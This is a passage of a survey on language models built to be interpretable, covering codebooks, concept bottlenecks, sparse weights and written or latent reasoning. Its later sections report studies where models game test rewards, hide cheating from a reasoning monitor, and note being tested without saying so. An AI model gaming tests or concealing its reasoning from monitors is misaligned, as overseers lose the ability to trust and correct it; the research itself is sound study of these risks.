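*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) constrains an ordinary transformer less severely. It gives each attention head or feedforward block a codebook, a list of learned vectors called codes. The model replaces each output of that head or block with the sum of the k codes most similar to it, so each code is either on or off. The researchers add the codebooks to a trained model and then train it further so that it can adapt to them.

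The first experiment used sequences from a machine with 100 states, each of which leads to ten others. The table shows how often the transitions in the model's own sequences were ones that the machine allows.

| Parts with codebooks | Codes per output | Allowed transitions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8 |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4 |
| Heads and feedforward blocks | 1 | 63.7 |
| Heads and feedforward blocks | 16 | 91.5 |
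| Heads and feedforward blocks | 128 | 95.8 |

Constraining only the attention heads barely reduces accuracy, but the unconstrained feedforward blocks can still do most of the computation. Tamkin and colleagues interpreted the model in the third row, where both parts use a single code. Its codes identified states of the machine with an average precision of 97%, compared with 71% for the best single neurons. When the researchers replaced the feedforward codes for one state with those for another, the model's predictions changed almost entirely to match the new state. This is strong evidence that the codes represent the states they are labeled with, but this model had lost a third of its accuracy.

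Their largest model had 410 million parameters and predicted text from Wikipedia. With eight codes per attention head, it predicted 46.7% of tokens correctly, compared with 50.5% without codebooks. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters also reached 46.7%, so the codebooks reduced accuracy about as much as removing 60% of the parameters. The researchers left the feedforward blocks in this model without codebooks, and the residual stream remains continuous in all versions.

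The researchers named the codes by reading the passages that activated them, and then tested some names by activating codes while the model generated text. Normally, 7.5% of its texts mentioned football. Activating one football code in each head that had one raised this to 47.5%, and replacing all the active codes in those heads raised it to 95%. Labels from example passages can still be hard to interpret. In a smaller model, a code for fighting was active on the word "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it.

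### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Unlike the codes, which are named after training, a concept bottleneck starts from a list of names. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds one to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. At each token, the model's last hidden vector feeds a few named components, such as "sport" and "business" for news. No short list of topics can determine the next word, so the model also has a layer of unnamed components beside the named ones, and a linear output layer takes both as input.

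The output layer in this design can bypass the named components by relying on the unnamed ones. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues trained a small classifier to recover the topic from the unnamed components, and trained those components to keep the classifier from doing better than chance. They then tested how well the named components detected the topic of a text, and how often setting one of them to a high value made the model write about the corresponding topic. The table gives both success rates in percent, with and without this adversarial training.

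| Texts | Detection, without | Detection, with | Steering, without | Steering, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 97 | 96 | 57 | 82 |
| Yelp reviews | 98 | 99 | 69 | 95 |
| News | 94 | 94 | 52 | 85 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99 | 99 | 21 | 76 |

Detection is almost identical in both versions, so only the intervention reveals that one of them largely bypasses its named components. The adversarial training may not remove the bypass completely, since the classifier is linear and the unnamed components could hold the topic in a form it cannot decode.

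To test whether their design made text less fluent, Sun and colleagues used the original Llama 3 to score text from their model and from an ordinary fine-tuned Llama. The score, called perplexity, is lower when the text is more predictable to Llama 3. Text from their model scored higher than the ordinary model's for Yelp reviews (13.0 versus 6.6) and news (18.3 versus 12.5), but slightly lower for encyclopedia entries. The researchers consider these differences unimportant because text that is not fluent can score around 500.

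They also built smaller models that only classify texts and have no unnamed layer. These use up to 476 concepts and are about as accurate as ordinary models, but part of that accuracy may come from leakage. An automatic method scores how well each concept fits each training text, and they then set the score to zero whenever the text and the concept belong to different classes. The target for "overpriced" is therefore zero for every positive Yelp review, even one that complains about the price, so the concept's value also indicates whether a review is negative. This correction raised accuracy on Yelp from 93% to 98%. Switching off "overpriced" in the trained model changed 2,726 reviews from negative to positive, and a separate model judged that 79% of these mentioned high prices. In the other 21%, the concept's value may have reflected general negativity, although the judging model also makes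 mistakes.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a larger model of this type, with 8 billion parameters. It divides the model's internal vector into about 33,000 "known" concepts with labels, about 100,000 "discovered" concepts that the model learns without labels, and a residual for everything else. The concepts affect the output linearly, so each prediction is an exact sum of contributions. The evidence for the model so far is mostly the company's own claims. Guide Labs says that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concepts, that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks, and that the model outperforms LLaMA2-7B on average with less training computation.

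The removal test is a sensible check for a bypass through the residual. But the 84% includes the discovered concepts, which outnumber the known ones three to one and aren't named in advance, so the figure doesn't show how much passes through the named ones. The comparison with LLaMA2-7B, an older model trained on different data, doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. Isolating it would take an unconstrained model trained with the same data and computation. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the components to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the labelled concepts affecting its decisions. The encyclopedia row in the table above shows this problem in another model.

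In all these models, the named components describe the step just before the output. The key-value cache, which carries the memory of the text, has no named components. A bottleneck just before the output is the weaker of the two placements discussed in the section on concepts.

### Fewer connections instead of named variables

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI constrained a transformer's connections without naming its variables. Training forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each component could interact with only a few others. For each of a set of simple tasks in Python code, the researchers then removed as much of the network as possible while keeping its performance. What remained was about 16 times smaller than what remained of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

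One task was to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The sparse model uses one component to detect a quotation mark and another to record whether it is single or double. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the string. When the researchers deleted only the circuit for a task, performance dropped sharply. This rules out another route through the network for the tasks they tested, at least on the inputs they used.

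The main drawback of the sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They also trained linear maps, called bridges, between a sparse model and an existing dense one. They hope to use the sparse model to interpret the dense one without having to replace it.

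A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the remaining weights have an understandable role on their own, which was much less common in the dense comparison models.

### A proposal for recurrent networks made of logic gates

A forum post, *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability*, argues for combining sparsity with a recurrent state. Each weight would be −1, 0 or 1, with most of them 0, and each component of the state would be on or off. The whole network would then be a circuit of logic gates and, strictly speaking, a finite automaton. Its author hopes that programs for simplifying and checking logic would make such a circuit understandable, and expects it to split into mostly independent modules.

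Readers agreed that recurrent networks might be easier to interpret but doubted most of the proposal's other claims. One argued that a network with such coarse values would need many more components to match a leading model, and would be no easier to interpret. Coarse values also make it harder to store several features in the same components without interference. Another reader guessed that the network might need 10,000 times as many weights, but thought this could be an advantage if each weight then did fewer things. A third asked how gradient descent could train such a network. The author replied that it can be trained with ordinary numbers that are gradually rounded, and conceded that the project was unlikely to succeed.

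The post reports no experiments, but the audit of Transformer Programs provides evidence on two of the hopes expressed in it. Rounding caused the addition model's drop from 90.5% to 14.2%. When Lee and colleagues used a logic solver to check a small program, the check took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven and did not finish in eight hours for length eight. Describing the network as a finite automaton doesn't help much either, because a state with only 100 on-off components has about 10³⁰ possible values, far too many for a transition table.

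### Written reasoning as a readable state

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token they write becomes their next input, so the text is part of their memory, as past outputs were in Jordan's 1986 network. A model can write about anything, so nobody has to choose a list of variables.

The model also has a memory outside the text, the key-value cache. The cache holds thousands of numbers per token, while a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. The model could therefore compute its answer in the cache while writing something unrelated. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that training can produce an extreme version of this. By writing rows of dots before answering, their small transformers solved problems that they could not solve when answering immediately.

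The architecture limits this bypass. Later tokens can use the output of layer 20 at an earlier token only in layer 21 and above, so a chain of dependent steps in the cache eventually runs out of layers. The model feeds each written token back in at the bottom layer. A calculation with more dependent steps than the layers allow must therefore pass through the text, though the text may not express it in a way people understand.

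In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a professor favours one option. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, they trained a model in six environments where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw. The model learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in five of the environments it mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

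A model needs no extra reasoning to follow a hint, so these tests may make the text look less reliable than it is on harder tasks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found the text more useful. Their model worked on programming tasks and sometimes cheated, for example by making the code's tests end early. A second model that read the reasoning caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. But when they used this monitor to penalise cheating during training, which put a soft constraint on the text, the text became less informative because the model learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention.

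One can also check the text against the model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. In Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not write that it was. Training rewards only the reconstruction, so it does not directly force the descriptions to be true. The researchers used other methods to confirm the cases they report.

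### Models that feed back vectors

Some models reason in hidden vectors instead of words. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, which feeds the model's last hidden vector back as its next input. They trained GPT-2, an old and small language model, on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with vectors a few at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent on school mathematics problems and on a logic task that requires finding a path through a network of statements, with the number of tokens or vectors the model generated in brackets.

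| Task | No reasoning | Written reasoning | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16.5 | 42.9 (25) | 34.1 (8) |
| Logic | 76.7 | 77.5 (49) | 97.0 (14) |

Vectors reduce the number of steps on both tasks but improve accuracy only on the logic task. Hao and colleagues suggest that a vector can represent several possible paths at once, while a written step can represent only one. In *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can search a graph by storing all the nodes reached so far in one vector.

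Later tests of what the vectors hold gave mixed results. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing Coconut's vectors had little effect on its answers, whereas disturbing written steps did affect answers, and that Coconut relied on shortcuts in the data. However, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) decoded intermediate results of simple three-step sums from some of the vectors in a similar model based on Llama, by applying the output weights.

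Recurrent-depth models feed vectors back within a single token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained one with 3.5 billion parameters in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Two layers read the input, a block of four layers then runs repeatedly, and two more produce the output. Writing e for the processed input and s for the state, the repeated block computes

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

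starting from random numbers. This is a recurrent network whose input stays constant, which is exactly the condition that fixed-point analysis requires. When Geiping and colleagues plotted the states, many settled at a fixed point, while others moved in orbits, including some for digits in mathematics problems. More repetitions improved performance on reasoning tasks, up to a limit that depended on the task.

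In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden reasoning steps in this model. If it worked through a sum step by step, the intermediate result should become readable before the final one. They found little evidence of this, and what they could decode changed abruptly from one layer of the block to the next. The model solved about 5% of school mathematics problems without writing out its steps, and about 25% when it wrote them. The Jacobian lens results for looped models in the previous section were similarly inconclusive.

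These vectors remove the limit on hidden computation described above. In a long calculation, an ordinary transformer has to feed intermediate results back to its bottom layer as tokens, which people can at least inspect. A model that feeds back vectors instead can continue for as many steps as its designers allow without writing anything.

### Too many variables, or no agreed list

Some of the obstacles to naming a large model's state come from scale, though the number of names is probably not the worst of them. At five minutes each, checking Steerling's 33,000 known concepts by hand would take one person about a year and a half (2,750 hours), and a language model could do much of the work. Interactions between concepts are harder, because 33,000 concepts form over 500 million pairs. Lee and colleagues could read every line of a program with 96 components but could not explain the whole program.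 Better methods might also reduce the losses from discrete training and sparse weights, since Friedman and colleagues could write accurate programs that training failed to find.

However, a larger model or a better training method would not supply the list of variables. Hydrologists can start from knowing that rain must either be stored somewhere or leave, and psychologists can choose a task with four keys, but the next sentence of a text can depend on almost anything, including facts and distinctions that nobody thought to name. As the theory section argues, a model limited to an insufficient list has to lose accuracy, leak or bypass. Sun and colleagues therefore add unnamed components, and Guide Labs includes discovered concepts and a residual.

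Many concepts also lack a true value to check against. Careful readers can disagree about whether a sentence is sarcastic, whereas two instruments measuring soil moisture in the same field should roughly agree. The labels for large models also mostly come from other models. This makes it hard to apply the leakage tests that need a true value, even for a concept on the list.

This is less of a problem when the question is narrow. Sun and colleagues trained a chatbot with four named components, two for whether a request is benign or harmful and two for whether the reply is benign or toxic. It classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and setting the reply components produced the intended kind of reply 91% of the time. Only the components that the operator wants to monitor or control need names, and the unnamed ones can handle the rest of the conversation.
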